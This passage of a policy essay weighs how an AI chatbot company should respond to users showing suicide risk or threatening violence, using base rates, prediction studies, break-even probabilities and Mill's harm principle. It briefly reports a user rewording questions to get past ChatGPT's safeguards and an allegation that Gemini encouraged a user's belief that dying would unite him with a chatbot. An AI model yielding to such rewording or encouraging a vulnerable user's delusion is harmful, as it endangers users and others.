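A conversation about suicide is also not an attempt, so a fairer comparison with the 1,000 attackers needs a rate of attempts. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) uses an American rate of 175 suicide attempts per 100,000 people a year, taken from hospital and emergency department records. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate and nobody made more than one attempt, 1.75 million of a billion users would attempt suicide in a year. The table applies the invented software to both dangers.

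| In one year, among a billion users | Serious violence (invented rate) | Suicide attempts (American rate) |
|---|---|---|
| People who will do it | 1,000 | 1.75 million |
| Correct flags | 950 | About 1.66 million |
| False flags | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Positive predictive value | About 0.1% | About 62% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but most of its suicide flags are right and almost all of its violence flags are wrong. No real software predicts suicide attempts nearly this well. With less accurate software, the percentage of correct flags would fall in both columns but would still be far lower for violence.

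These frequencies limit where a company can set each threshold. Weak signs of violence barely help predict who is dangerous, so a company that called the police over them would nearly always report harmless people. It can respond to weak signs in the chat, where a mistake does little harm, but it needs much stronger evidence before it involves the police.

A weak sign of suicide is more informative than a weak sign of violence, but there are too many for people to review. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each conversation, reading conversations from 1.5 million users every week would take more than 3,000 full-time staff. Reading the million false flags for violence over a year would take about forty. Automatic replies don't require staff to read each conversation, which is a practical reason to give the helpline number freely.

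The frequency of suicide attempts doesn't justify sending the police to everyone who seems suicidal, either. At the American rate, a billion users would make about 34,000 attempts a week. Even if everyone who made an attempt had told ChatGPT about it that week, they would be only about 2% of the 1.5 million users who showed signs of planning or intent. The other 98% might be in great distress, and some might attempt suicide later, but none would that week.

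### What clinical tools have achieved

Psychiatrists and statisticians have tried for decades to identify dangerous or suicidal patients, usually with better information than a chat log. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies that sorted patients into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of the higher-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the lower-risk patients. The higher-risk groups included only 56% of the patients who died by suicide. Newer studies predicted suicide no better than older ones.

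*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 statistical models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models classified people well overall, but someone they marked as high risk usually had a 1% or lower chance of dying by suicide. The review concluded that health systems should not yet use the models.

A model can rank people well and still be wrong about most of those it flags. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018) used health records to score visits to American clinics. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths, so the scores are very useful for deciding whom a clinic should call first. Yet only 5.4% of those high-scoring visits were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, and 0.26% by a suicide death.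 The study used separate models for attempts and deaths, which ranked patients about equally well. The percentage for deaths is about twenty times lower because deaths are rarer.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in a newer review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They examined 167 models, of which researchers had tested only 14 on new groups of patients, and found that five of those performed well. They argue that the evidence doesn't support general pessimism about predicting suicide, because many of the 167 models rank people by risk about as well as models that doctors use for heart disease. But most of the data came from sources such as medical records, which an AI company doesn't have.

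Tools for predicting violence appear to do better than the suicide models, but the choice of people they were tested on weakens that comparison. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined data on almost 25,000 people from 73 samples. The tools for violence identified 92% of the people who later became violent. In a typical sample, 41% of the people they flagged went on to commit violence, a far higher share of correct predictions than for any of the suicide models.

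However, about 32% of the people in a typical sample became violent, so someone who flagged patients at random would have been right about a third of the time. The tools caught most violent people largely by flagging most people, including 64% of those who never became violent. A flag multiplied the odds of violence by only about 1.4. If a reviewer at an AI company were equally accurate, a flag would raise the estimated risk for a random user from one in a million to about one in 700,000. Counting only "high risk" ratings, and not "moderate" ones, produced fewer false alarms but missed more violent people.

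Later research has not changed this much. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. Given one patient who became violent again and one who didn't, the main tools gave the violent one the higher score 64% to 72% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The typical figure for suicide models in new groups of patients was 81%. The difference doesn't prove that violence is harder to predict than suicide, because nearly everyone leaving a secure hospital has a history of violence or crime, and such similar people are hard to rank.

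### What language models can judge from text

Recent results for language models look much better than any of these. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* reports that GPT-4o Mini and a combination of models flagged 94% of the risky entries in a set of synthetic patient journals and cleared 91% of the rest. In a clinic where half the entries were risky, about nine flags in ten would be right. But if software with the same accuracy scanned a billion users, 1.5 million of them suicidal, it would flag about 90 million people who weren't, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

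The accuracy of these models also depends on what counts as the right answer. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) had six clinicians rate 151 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. Two clinicians rating the same conversation agreed on the severity of the suicide risk 65.7% of the time. A GPT-4o model acting as a judge matched the clinicians' consensus 77.5% of the time.

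A single clinician would probably also agree with the consensus more often than with one colleague, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks, so the model's agreement with it doesn't show that the model was better than the clinicians. The low agreement between clinicians matters more to a company that relies on human review, because it suggests that the same suicidal user could get a different response depending on who read the conversation. The benchmark covers suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence, so it shows little about how reviewers would rate Ben's threat to shoot a colleague.

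*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 391,000 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A Gemini model searched the messages, and two of the researchers checked every message it flagged as suicidal or violent. They agreed with 69 of its 81 suicide flags (85%) but only 82 of its 133 violence flags (62%).

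If that gap holds more widely, violence flags are less reliable, apart from the question of whether the user will act. One likely reason is that people use violent language loosely, in jokes, stories and complaints about their boss. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions several times to help the model separate role play from sincere statements. But the study covered only 19 users, all of whom had shown signs of delusion, so the percentages may be quite different for ordinary users. The researchers also checked only messages the model had flagged as violent or suicidal, so the figures don't show how many such messages it missed.

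Suicidal language can also be hard to recognize. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, researchers tried to find it in what teenagers typed on their phones. Without examples, GPT-4o mini did not clearly separate suicidal language from general signs of depression or anxiety, so the researchers gave it eight labelled examples. On violence, *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes that people often disagree about what counts as violent content online, and that researchers have tended to overlook how badly language models can misread the offline context of a quarrel.

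All of these studies measure whether a model reads text the way people do, not whether it can predict what the writer will do. A simulated patient can't attempt suicide, and a real person can write a sincerely violent message without acting on it. To test prediction, researchers would have to score real users' conversations, follow those users for months or years, and find out from death, hospital or police records who had acted. The older studies of psychiatric patients did test prediction, which is partly why their results look so much worse.

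### Attackers who tell someone first

Some attackers tell someone before the attack that they intend to do harm, which is known as leakage. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, each with at least four deaths. They found that 79 of the shooters (46.5%) had leaked their intent, including 12 of the 13 who attacked schools below college level.

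These numbers are probably too low because they are based on public sources, and some warnings never become public. Earlier studies, most of them smaller, reported leakage in 58% to 87% of cases.

Peterson and colleagues studied only people who had attacked, so they can say how many attackers had made such threats, but not how many people who make them go on to attack. If 10,000 Americans a year made similar threats (an invented figure), that would be 540,000 people over the 54 years of the study. The 79 who carried out a mass shooting would be about one in 6,800 of them. The true number of threats could easily be much higher, which would make the share even smaller. Some of the others may have committed violence that killed fewer people, which the study did not count.

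The study also shows that the two dangers often occur in the same person. Of the 79 shooters who leaked their intent, 35 had been suicidal before the attack and another 29 intended to die in it, for a total of 81%. Among the shooters who told nobody, the share was more than 60%. Peterson and colleagues conclude that leakage often looks more like a cry for help than a bid for fame, and they warn that criminal charges could make the person's crisis worse.

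This is a good reason for a reviewer who sees a threat to look for signs of suicide too, but it gives little reason to treat suicidal users as potential killers. About four in five of the shooters who leaked their plans were suicidal or meant to die, which is 64 people in 54 years. By comparison, about 1.5 million users may show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week.

Violent and suicidal language can also suggest the wrong outcome. The chats Moore and colleagues studied include those of a person who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. This person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A reviewer who saw only the threat might have prepared for an attack on OpenAI's staff.

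The shooters in the study mostly revealed their intent in person, to a partner, a colleague or a classmate, and ten of the 79 did so online. The data end in 2019, so they can't show how often attackers reveal their intent to a chatbot. People may tell a chatbot more than they would tell a friend, or they may ask it only practical questions without mentioning why.

### Target, means and timing

AI companies can make fewer false reports if they report only users who name a target, a means and a time. Most people who are angry at a colleague never choose a weapon and a day, so these details distinguish planning from venting better than angry words do.

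In the invented example, human review left 855 attackers and 10,000 harmless people. Suppose that 40% of those attackers and 2% of the harmless people had given all three details. If the company reported only those who had, it would report 342 attackers and 200 harmless people, so 63% of the people it reported would be attackers, instead of 8%. But it would miss 658 of the 1,000 attackers, up from 145.

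Attackers' threats are often vague. Of the 79 shooters who leaked their intentions, 44 threatened violence only in general terms and did not mention a shooting. Peterson and colleagues warn that looking only for specific threats may miss chances to intervene. Timing is an especially unreliable test of danger. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of research on people who killed a partner, found that killers had announced their intention anywhere from one day to two years in advance. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's flagged conversations took place about eight months before the shooting.

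Specific details can also mislead in the other direction. A thriller writer may supply a target, a rifle and a date.

OpenAI stopped requiring these details at some point before February 2026. In the invented example, dropping the requirement would lead the company to report another 513 attackers, far more than it reported under the strict rule. It would also report another 9,800 harmless people, or about 19 for each additional attacker.

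A company can get more details without loosening the rule by having its chatbot ask for them. If Ben writes that he is going to hurt somebody, the chatbot can ask whom he means, whether he has a weapon with him and what he plans to do tonight, much as a crisis counsellor would. Vowels and colleagues found that current models are worse at this than at other parts of a difficult conversation. Across 125 configurations, the models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, and the worst scored 22.1. Better questions would help the reviewer, although a user who realized why the chatbot was asking might stop answering.

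### How likely is likely enough?

A company can't be certain who will attack, so it has to decide how likely an attack must be before it reports someone. The break-even probability is the probability of harm above which acting does more good than harm, and it depends on what the company does in response.

Let p be the probability that a user will do the harm if nobody acts. Let B be the benefit of acting when the danger is real, and C the cost of acting when it isn't. If the company acts, it has a probability p of gaining B and a probability 1 − p of causing C. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

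p × B > (1 − p) × C

Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p × (B + C) > C. Dividing by B + C gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (B + C)

If acting on a real danger does as much good as acting on a false alarm does harm, the company should act only when the danger is more likely than not to be real. If the good is 99 times as large as the harm, a 1% probability is enough. The threshold for showing a helpline number can therefore be much lower than the threshold for reporting someone to the police, because a mistake does much less harm.

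B must include the chance that acting will work. Suppose preventing an attack is worth 1,000 times the harm of a mistaken police visit. If a report always prevented the attack, the break-even probability would be about 0.1%. If it worked only one time in ten, B would be 100 times C, and the break-even probability would be about 1%. This matters for a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the police had already visited the home and taken guns.

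Ross and colleagues calculated how accurate predictions of suicide attempts must be to justify the cost of two kinds of help for American patients. Follow-up contact, such as phone calls, cost $96 per patient and reduced suicide attempts by 17%. It was worth the money if at least 0.8% of the patients who received it would otherwise have attempted suicide within a year. A course of therapy cost $1,088 and reduced attempts by 53%. It was worth the money if at least 1.7% would otherwise have attempted suicide. The therapy cost about eleven times as much, but its threshold was only about twice as high because it worked much better.

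This is a strong reply to the claim that a positive predictive value near 1% makes a model useless. A model's usefulness depends on what the clinic does with the prediction. But the calculation doesn't transfer to police visits. Its threshold for good value was $150,000 per additional year of healthy life, and the costs it included were mainly money and time. The help it modeled was also something patients could decline, and didn't involve sending armed officers to their homes.

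A company should also compare the break-even probability with the probability for each group it might report, rather than the average for everyone. Suppose the break-even probability for a police report is 6%. In the invented example, 63% of the specific threats are real, compared with about 5% of the vague ones, so the company should report the first group and find a less intrusive response for the second. If it used the average, it would report both groups, because about 8% of all 10,900 people are attackers. Reporting both would be right if the break-even probability were 1%.

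All of this assumes that the company knows p. The formula needs a probability that matches how often people really act, and a score can rank users correctly without providing one. Researchers call this match calibration, and they seldom check it. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked calibration for only 15 of the 167 suicide models, and Ogonah and colleagues found one such check in 50 studies of violence tools. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its own flags. It could start by asking the police, after each referral, whether the person had a weapon, had taken steps towards an attack or had already threatened the victim. The answers would not show what would have happened without the report, and they would not cover users whom the company had decided not to refer.

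## Are there good reasons to treat the two dangers differently?

The break-even formula is the same for suicide and violence, so different rules for Ana and Ben have to be justified by some difference between the two dangers. People usually cite that Ana risks only her own life, that reporting Ben means accusing him of something, that suicidal people have a helpline to call, that violent talk is harder to interpret, and that people expect their chats to be private. Each of these might justify a more intrusive response to one danger, a higher threshold for one, or neither.

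### Whose life is at risk

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Applied to a chatbot company, this harm principle gives the following argument:

1. Nobody may coerce a competent adult purely for that adult's own good.
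2. Sending police to Ana against her wishes would coerce her for her own good.
3. Sending police to Ben would coerce him to protect his colleague.
4. So a company may send police to Ben, but not to Ana.

The argument applies only to force. Mill accepted reasoning or pleading with someone, so a company can accept the principle and still show Ana a helpline or contact the sister she chose as her contact.

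The obvious objection is that many suicidal people are in no state to choose. The Blog of the APA's *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025) notes that they may be acting on impulse, overwhelmed by their current suffering, or ill. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Hard paternalists would sometimes override even a free and informed choice, while soft paternalists, according to Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998), would interfere only when the choice was not substantially voluntary.

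Mill's example was a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may grab him, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the man knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to die, a soft paternalist has to let him cross.

Mill also made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too agitated or absorbed to think clearly. OpenAI's rule against involving police looks weakest in roughly these cases.

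The autonomy argument hardly applies to minors. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported that Sam Altman called it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a suicidal minor whose parents OpenAI couldn't reach. Psychosis weakens the argument in a similar way. Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini encouraged his son to believe that dying would unite him with a chatbot. Someone who believes this is like a man who doesn't know that the bridge is broken.

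A passing crisis is a harder case. If Ana would be glad next month that somebody had stopped her, a soft paternalist can justify delaying her briefly to find out what she really wants. But the chatbot can start by asking her, and her sister can follow up. Calling the police would be justified only if nothing gentler would work in time.

So Mill's principle doesn't support a rule that no amount of evidence can justify sending help to a suicidal adult. The better defence of OpenAI's rule is practical. Arneson mentions an argument that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, even if some individual interventions are justified. Altman has guessed that as many as 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. That is about one in a thousand of the weekly users who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If police visited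 all of them, most visits would go to people who were not about to die, though a company could send police only to those in the most immediate danger.

Few people oppose paternalism strictly. Cholbi, in *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, observes that opposing it is harder in practice than in theory, because many people who think they oppose it also support compulsory seat belts.

If anything, Mill's principle supports a lower threshold for violence than for self-harm, since protecting others is the one purpose for which he allowed force. A defender of the higher threshold for violence could reply that Ben is probably harmless, and that Mill himself warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them. That is a good reason to want solid evidence about Ben, but not to want more evidence about him than about Ana before sending police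 to either of them.

The autonomy argument therefore justifies a difference in the level of response, and only for adults who can think clearly.

### The person who doesn't know

Victims' families can make a stronger argument for reporting Ben than the harm principle alone provides. Ana knows that she is in danger and can call the number on her screen, but Ben's colleague doesn't know about the threat to him. If only OpenAI knows and it doesn't tell anyone, he can't protect himself by locking his door, staying at home or asking the police for protection. He also never agreed to bear this risk so that ChatGPT's users could have more privacy.

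This gives moral force to Edelson's question about whether OpenAI considered the risk of staying silent. It is also a reason to warn the colleague as well as the police.

Police can also discover things that a company can't. On 14 October 2026, US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with Van Rootselaar to plan the Tumbler Ridge attack, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. The charge is still an allegation, and it would matter to the June 2025 decision only if the two were already in contact by then. If they were, investigators might have found a second person whom OpenAI could not have seen in her chats.

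The best objection to the bereaved families' argument is that they see only the reports a company failed to make. The people it would have reported by mistake have no lawyer and no campaign, mostly because they don't know they were nearly reported. Their interests matter too, but they don't cancel the argument, because someone whom police question by mistake can usually clear up the error afterwards, while a shooting can't be undone. The families' argument supports both a more intrusive response to violence and a lower threshold than a company would choose if it thought mainly about its users.

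### Help and accusation

A company that reports Ben is telling the police that he may be about to commit murder. If mistaken, that accusation usually does far more damage than a mistaken attempt to help Ana by showing her a helpline, so the company should need stronger evidence before making it.

The harm a report does to a user depends partly on where the user lives. In Florida, where a written threat can itself be a crime, a company's report may give police the main evidence of an offence. "We have to take that threat seriously," the sheriff said after deputies arrested the woman who called AI her diary, according to Constantin. In Brazil, the law normally recognizes a crime only once someone begins to carry it out. The farmer whom OpenAI reported there had not been charged by mid-September, but he had spent 54 days in custody.

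Children can get into similar trouble. Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend* describes a 13-year-old boy who used a school account to ask how to kill a friend in the middle of class. The school's Gaggle software flagged the question, staff told the officer stationed at the school, and police arrested him. The boy said he was joking about a classmate who was bothering him.

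The argument's weakness is that it compares a helpline for Ana with a police report about Ben. If police visit them both, a mistake can badly harm Ana too, though Ben has more to lose because he may also get a criminal record. But a correct report about him also does more good, because it may save someone who did nothing to create the danger. If a report about violence does three times as much harm as a welfare check when mistaken, and three times as much good when correct, the break-even probability is the same for both.

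The risk of a wrongful accusation therefore supports a somewhat higher threshold for reporting violence to police, unless the extra good from reporting outweighs that risk. It doesn't justify offering Ben no help, because suggesting that he talk to someone doesn't accuse him of anything.

Many clinicians would go further and say that a person who admits to wanting to kill someone may be asking for help not to do it, and will stop admitting it if the only response is a ban and a visit from the police. This fits Peterson and colleagues' finding that leaked plans often resemble a cry for help. In health care, decisions to report are made within a relationship that carries other duties. Sophie Nunnelley lists these in *When ChatGPT becomes your therapist*: to protect the patient's privacy, act in the patient's interest, meet standards of care and obtain informed consent. Those duties make it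 safe for patients to say frightening things, and none of them applies to a chatbot.

Nunnelley, who teaches health law in Ottawa, concludes that a duty to report is only a small part of the problem and that governments should regulate the whole relationship between chatbots and the people who confide in them. She is probably right about the long run. In the meantime, a company that already reports users can decide how it speaks to them before it reports them.

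### Where each of them can turn

A company can offer only the help that exists, and someone who is afraid he might hurt a colleague has no helpline as familiar as a suicide line. On this argument, a chatbot can reasonably offer Ana more help than Ben.

But Ben has more options than this suggests. In Britain, the charity Respect runs a phone line for people worried about their own abuse of a partner, and Stop It Now runs one for adults worried about their sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children. Neither service is meant for a man with a grudge at work, but 988 takes calls about any emotional crisis. Its counsellors can talk to someone who is furious and has a gun in his car.

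Many schools, universities and large employers also run threat-assessment teams, which usually include managers, mental health staff and a police officer. When somebody reports a worrying remark, the team finds out what was said and why, talks to the person who said it and to people who know him, and looks for practical steps towards an attack, such as getting a weapon. Then the team tries to change his situation. It might arrange counselling, help to settle his grievance, persuade a relative to lock up the guns, keep checking on him for months, and warn the person he threatened. It can ask for an arrest if it needs one.

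Virginia requires its public schools to have such teams. In Britain, police officers and health service staff work together at the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which handles people obsessed with public figures and often steers them into treatment. This work's success is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. OpenAI would also rarely know which team to call, since it may not know where Ben works. In practice, the police would have to contact the right team.

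Researchers have also paid less attention to this part of the problem. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond when a user brings them a grievance. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, used it to test 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalizing someone. Jankowicz writes that almost nobody else is measuring this risk.

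Some of this help is missing because companies haven't built it. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it planned one-click access to emergency services and was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute. There is no obvious reason to limit either to people at risk of suicide. The shortage of services for Ben can justify addressing suicide first, but not setting a higher threshold for noticing him or responding to him more harshly.

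### Ambiguous words

If talk of violence raises false alarms more often than talk of suicide, a company seems to have a reason to require more evidence before acting on it. OpenAI says that violent talk can be "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous". According to a Dominican Republic Post reprint, Fazl Barez, who studies AI safety at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. He said a low threshold could flag a novelist working out a murder plot.

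Suicidal language, like violent language, can be misleading. Songwriters, philosophy students and bereaved people all write about suicide, and someone who writes "I want to die" may only be dreading an exam. Violent language may still be harder to judge, since the model in Moore and colleagues' study was right less often about violence than about suicide.

Even so, ambiguity isn't a reason to raise the threshold if the threshold is a probability of harm. Suppose a company calls the police whenever it thinks the chance of serious harm is at least 5%. It might estimate a 1% chance for an ambiguous threat, which is already below the threshold. If it then raises the threshold to 10% because threats are ambiguous, it counts the same uncertainty twice, and won't call the police about a clear threat for which it estimates a 7% chance.

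A company may therefore need plainer words from Ben than from Ana to reach the same estimate of danger.

### Privacy

OpenAI's stated reason for not referring self-harm cases to police was privacy, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Ben's conversation is just as private, so OpenAI has to explain why privacy is enough to keep Ana's messages from the police but not his.

Civil-liberties groups would probably accept the point and extend the protection to him. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, calls chat logs "repositories of our most sensitive and revealing information" and says police who want them must get a warrant. A company's voluntary report bypasses that safeguard. A judge might refuse to let police search Ben's chats on a hunch, but OpenAI's staff can read them after software flags them and send police the worst parts.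 Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build such a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far". She added that it was hard to dismiss the worry that AI gives people information that could help them commit mass killings.

Her objection also covers Ana, because the software has to check Ana's messages too. Someone could accept scanning only in Ana's case because the results stay in the chat or go to someone she chose, but they would then be objecting to what happens after the scan.

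According to Futurism, when critics learned that OpenAI reports users, they quoted Altman's earlier argument that users should have the kind of privacy they have with a "therapist or a lawyer or a doctor". The comparison helps OpenAI more than the critics thought, because a therapist's confidentiality wouldn't fully protect Ben or Ana either. The public defender Stephen Hardwick raised the harder case of criminal defence lawyers, who write about crimes all day and depend on confidentiality.

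Privacy is a reason to share as little as possible about both users, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI may share one user's messages and not the other's. Ben gives up his claim to privacy only if he is really planning to hurt someone, which the company doesn't know when it reads his messages. His colleague's life outweighs his privacy if the danger is real enough, but that is the harm principle again.

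### Causes that aren't reasons

Some explanations of why companies treat the two dangers differently don't justify doing so. To test whether a reason justifies the difference, we can ask whether it would still count if the company could not be sued, fined or embarrassed.

Lawsuits over teenage suicides are not a good reason to treat the two dangers differently. Techdirt argues that demands for accountability after Adam Raine's death backfired by leading OpenAI to scan conversations and report people to police. If so, a suit about suicide led to a policy on violence, which would be an odd way to design a policy on either. But OpenAI's post from that week shows only that such cases affected when the company described its procedures, not that they led it to start referring users to police. The company wrote that it had planned to say more later and was speaking now because of "recent heartbreaking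 cases".

Laws that require a protocol only for suicide explain why a company would build that protocol first, but they are not evidence that Ben needs less attention. Political pressure explains some changes in the other direction. The Law Bytes Podcast's *The Privacy and Surveillance Risks of AI Chatbot Reporting to Police* (2026) describes how the Canadian debate moved to police reporting duties and possible AI regulation within ten days of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. That is very little time to work out how many harmless people a new rule would affect.

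Companies are also afraid of looking like informers. After OpenAI disclosed its referrals, one commenter quoted by Futurism wrote that it was no longer paranoid to suspect ChatGPT of forwarding "interesting" content to the government. A company that loses customers over this suspicion has a commercial motive to set a high threshold. But fear of being reported may also stop a suicidal person from confiding in anyone, which matters regardless of profit. OpenAI's worry about the "distress" of an unexpected police visit is another non-commercial reason, and it applies to both Ana and Ben.

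### When the same person is both

OpenAI once gave an example that fits neither the procedure for self-harm nor the one for threats to others. A user who hasn't slept for two nights tells ChatGPT that he feels invincible and can drive around the clock. He doesn't want to die and isn't threatening anyone, but he could crash and kill himself and a family in another car. OpenAI's answer was to have ChatGPT explain that going without sleep is dangerous and suggest that he rest. This is sensible, and ChatGPT can do it without first deciding whether he is a danger to himself or to others.

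Both dangers were more serious in the Brazilian farmer's case. According to Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a BBC report, he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the person had refused because the son was a child. He also wrote about buying a gun and shooting at police officers so that they would kill him. Investigators say he asked about poisons, including ricin, and reworded his questions to get past ChatGPT's safeguards.

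Police believed he meant to kill the boy before 20 June and arrested him on 19 June. At his property they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which they thought might point to suicide. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and did nothing to carry out a plan. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an AI-written summary, credits OpenAI's alert with preventing potential harm. That is plausible, but the police were still trying to establish it in September.

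Under its rule on self-harm, OpenAI would not have reported him to the police, but it reported him under its rule on violence. With a child at risk, the rule on violence should take priority. But his wish to die should change how the police approach him, because a man who hopes that officers will shoot him may welcome an armed raid. Officers told only about the threat will come prepared for a gunman. If they also know that he is suicidal, they can bring a negotiator or wait until he is away from his weapons.

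Separate systems can also miss such a person. Suppose one system sends a case to a reviewer when the chance of suicide reaches 5%, and the other when the chance of violence reaches 5%. A user with a 4% chance of suicide and a 3% chance of violence reaches neither threshold, but the chance that he will kill himself or attack someone could be as high as 7% if the two would rarely happen together. If they would usually happen together, the chance is closer to 4%, but the likely outcome is then a murder-suicide, as in the Soelberg case.

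A reviewer should also take a threat more seriously if the person making it is suicidal, because prison may not deter someone who plans to die.

The case for leaving a suicidal adult alone depends on his being a danger only to himself, so it fails once he seriously threatens someone else. There is still a case for offering him help. The restrictions on the farmer since his release may protect his son, but they do nothing to treat the farmer's wish to die.

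## What would a consistent escalation policy look like?

A company with a consistent policy asks the same five questions about Ana and Ben: how likely the harm is, how grave it would be, how soon it could happen, what would help, and what harm a mistake could do. The company can still treat them differently, but only where the answers differ.

Under OpenAI's published rules, some answers can't change the outcome. The company would contact only someone Ana had already named, however much danger she was in. For Ben, it describes no step where a reviewer considers whether something less drastic than a police report would work.

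The answer to the last question should still take account of Ana's right to make her own decisions, because an unwanted police visit overrides her wishes as well as frightening her. But a grave enough danger can outweigh that right.

### Putting numbers on the responses

The break-even probability is C / (B + C), where B is the good a response does when the danger is real and C is the harm it does when there is no danger. The values in the table are invented and are measured in units of the harm done by one unnecessary helpline message.

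| Response | C | B | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | 1 | 100 | About 1% |
| Police report about a threat to someone else | 100 | 1,000 | About 9% |
| Police visit to a suicidal user | 100 | 300 | 25% |

Ana's life is worth as much as the colleague's. Visiting her has less benefit only because the example assumes that a visit to her prevents a death less often than a visit to Ben. Officers can take Ben's gun or warn the colleague, but if they find Ana calm and leave, she may still have the pills.

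With these values, a company could consistently report Ben at 9% and wait for 25% before sending police to Ana, but a rule against ever sending anyone to her would be inconsistent.

The gap between the two thresholds depends heavily on the value of 300 for B. If visits to suicidal people worked three times as well, B would be 900 and the threshold would fall to 10%, close to Ben's. If they worked a third as well, the threshold would rise to 50%. Nobody has published the figures that would show which value is closest.

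The formula also compares a response with doing nothing, but a company usually has other options. Suppose Ana's sister can be at her door in twenty minutes, and her visit alone would bring 200 of the 300 units of benefit. Sending police as well would add only 100 units and still risk 100 units of harm, so the break-even probability for sending them rises to 50%. The same reasoning applies to Ben if a friend could persuade him to hand over the gun. So a company should call the police only when lesser steps would probably fail or take too long.

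### A model policy

| Level of response | Danger to the user | Danger to others | If the user is a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reply in the chat | Supportive answer, questions about plan and timing, a crisis line | The same, with a line that takes calls about anger; no help with planning | The same |
| 2. Restriction on the account | No ban for being in distress | Pause or ban for planning violence, after an offer of help and a decision about levels 3 and 4 | The same, with a notice to a parent if that is safe |
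| 3. Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Trusted contact, after telling the user | Trusted contact, if the user agreed to this in advance and the contact isn't a possible target | A parent, or another responsible adult if the parent is a danger or a target |
| 4. Notice to police or emergency services | Crisis team where one exists, otherwise an ambulance or police, if death is likely soon and lesser steps would fail | Police, with a request to warn the person threatened, if an attack is likely enough and lesser steps would fail | The same, after trying to reach a parent if there is time |

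The biggest change for Ben is that somebody offers him help. Darren Zhou, who told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend, had to complete psychological treatment as part of his sentence, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). The early weeks, when he was writing about the breakup, would have been a good time to suggest counselling, and ChatGPT may have done so.

The model policy also requires a reviewer to decide whether to contact the user's family or the police before closing the account, because the company can no longer monitor the user after a ban. The reviewer then watches for a new account.

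Notifying family needs more care when the danger is to others. Ana agreed that her sister could be told about self-harm, but she didn't agree that her sister could be told about a threat to kill someone. When adults name a contact, a company could ask whether to notify that person about self-harm, threats to others, or both. The reviewer should also check who the contact is, because notifying the wrong person could put that person in danger.

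One reviewer should handle the whole case when a user shows signs of both dangers, so that nobody judges either risk alone.

### Four test cases

The Tumbler Ridge messages of June 2025 are the hardest of the four. Suppose again that one in a thousand people who write scenes of gun violence like these goes on to kill. A mass shooting is far worse than the single killing in the table, so let B be 10,000. The break-even probability for a police visit is then about 1%, ten times the assumed risk, so on these assumptions the messages alone wouldn't justify a visit.

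But a trained threat assessor at the RCMP could check the name against police files without sending officers to the user's home. Suppose this check does an innocent user 5 units of harm, mostly to privacy, and keeps half of the benefit, or 5,000 units. The break-even probability then falls to 0.1%, which equals the assumed risk. What the police already knew about her might then have raised the estimate well above 1%.

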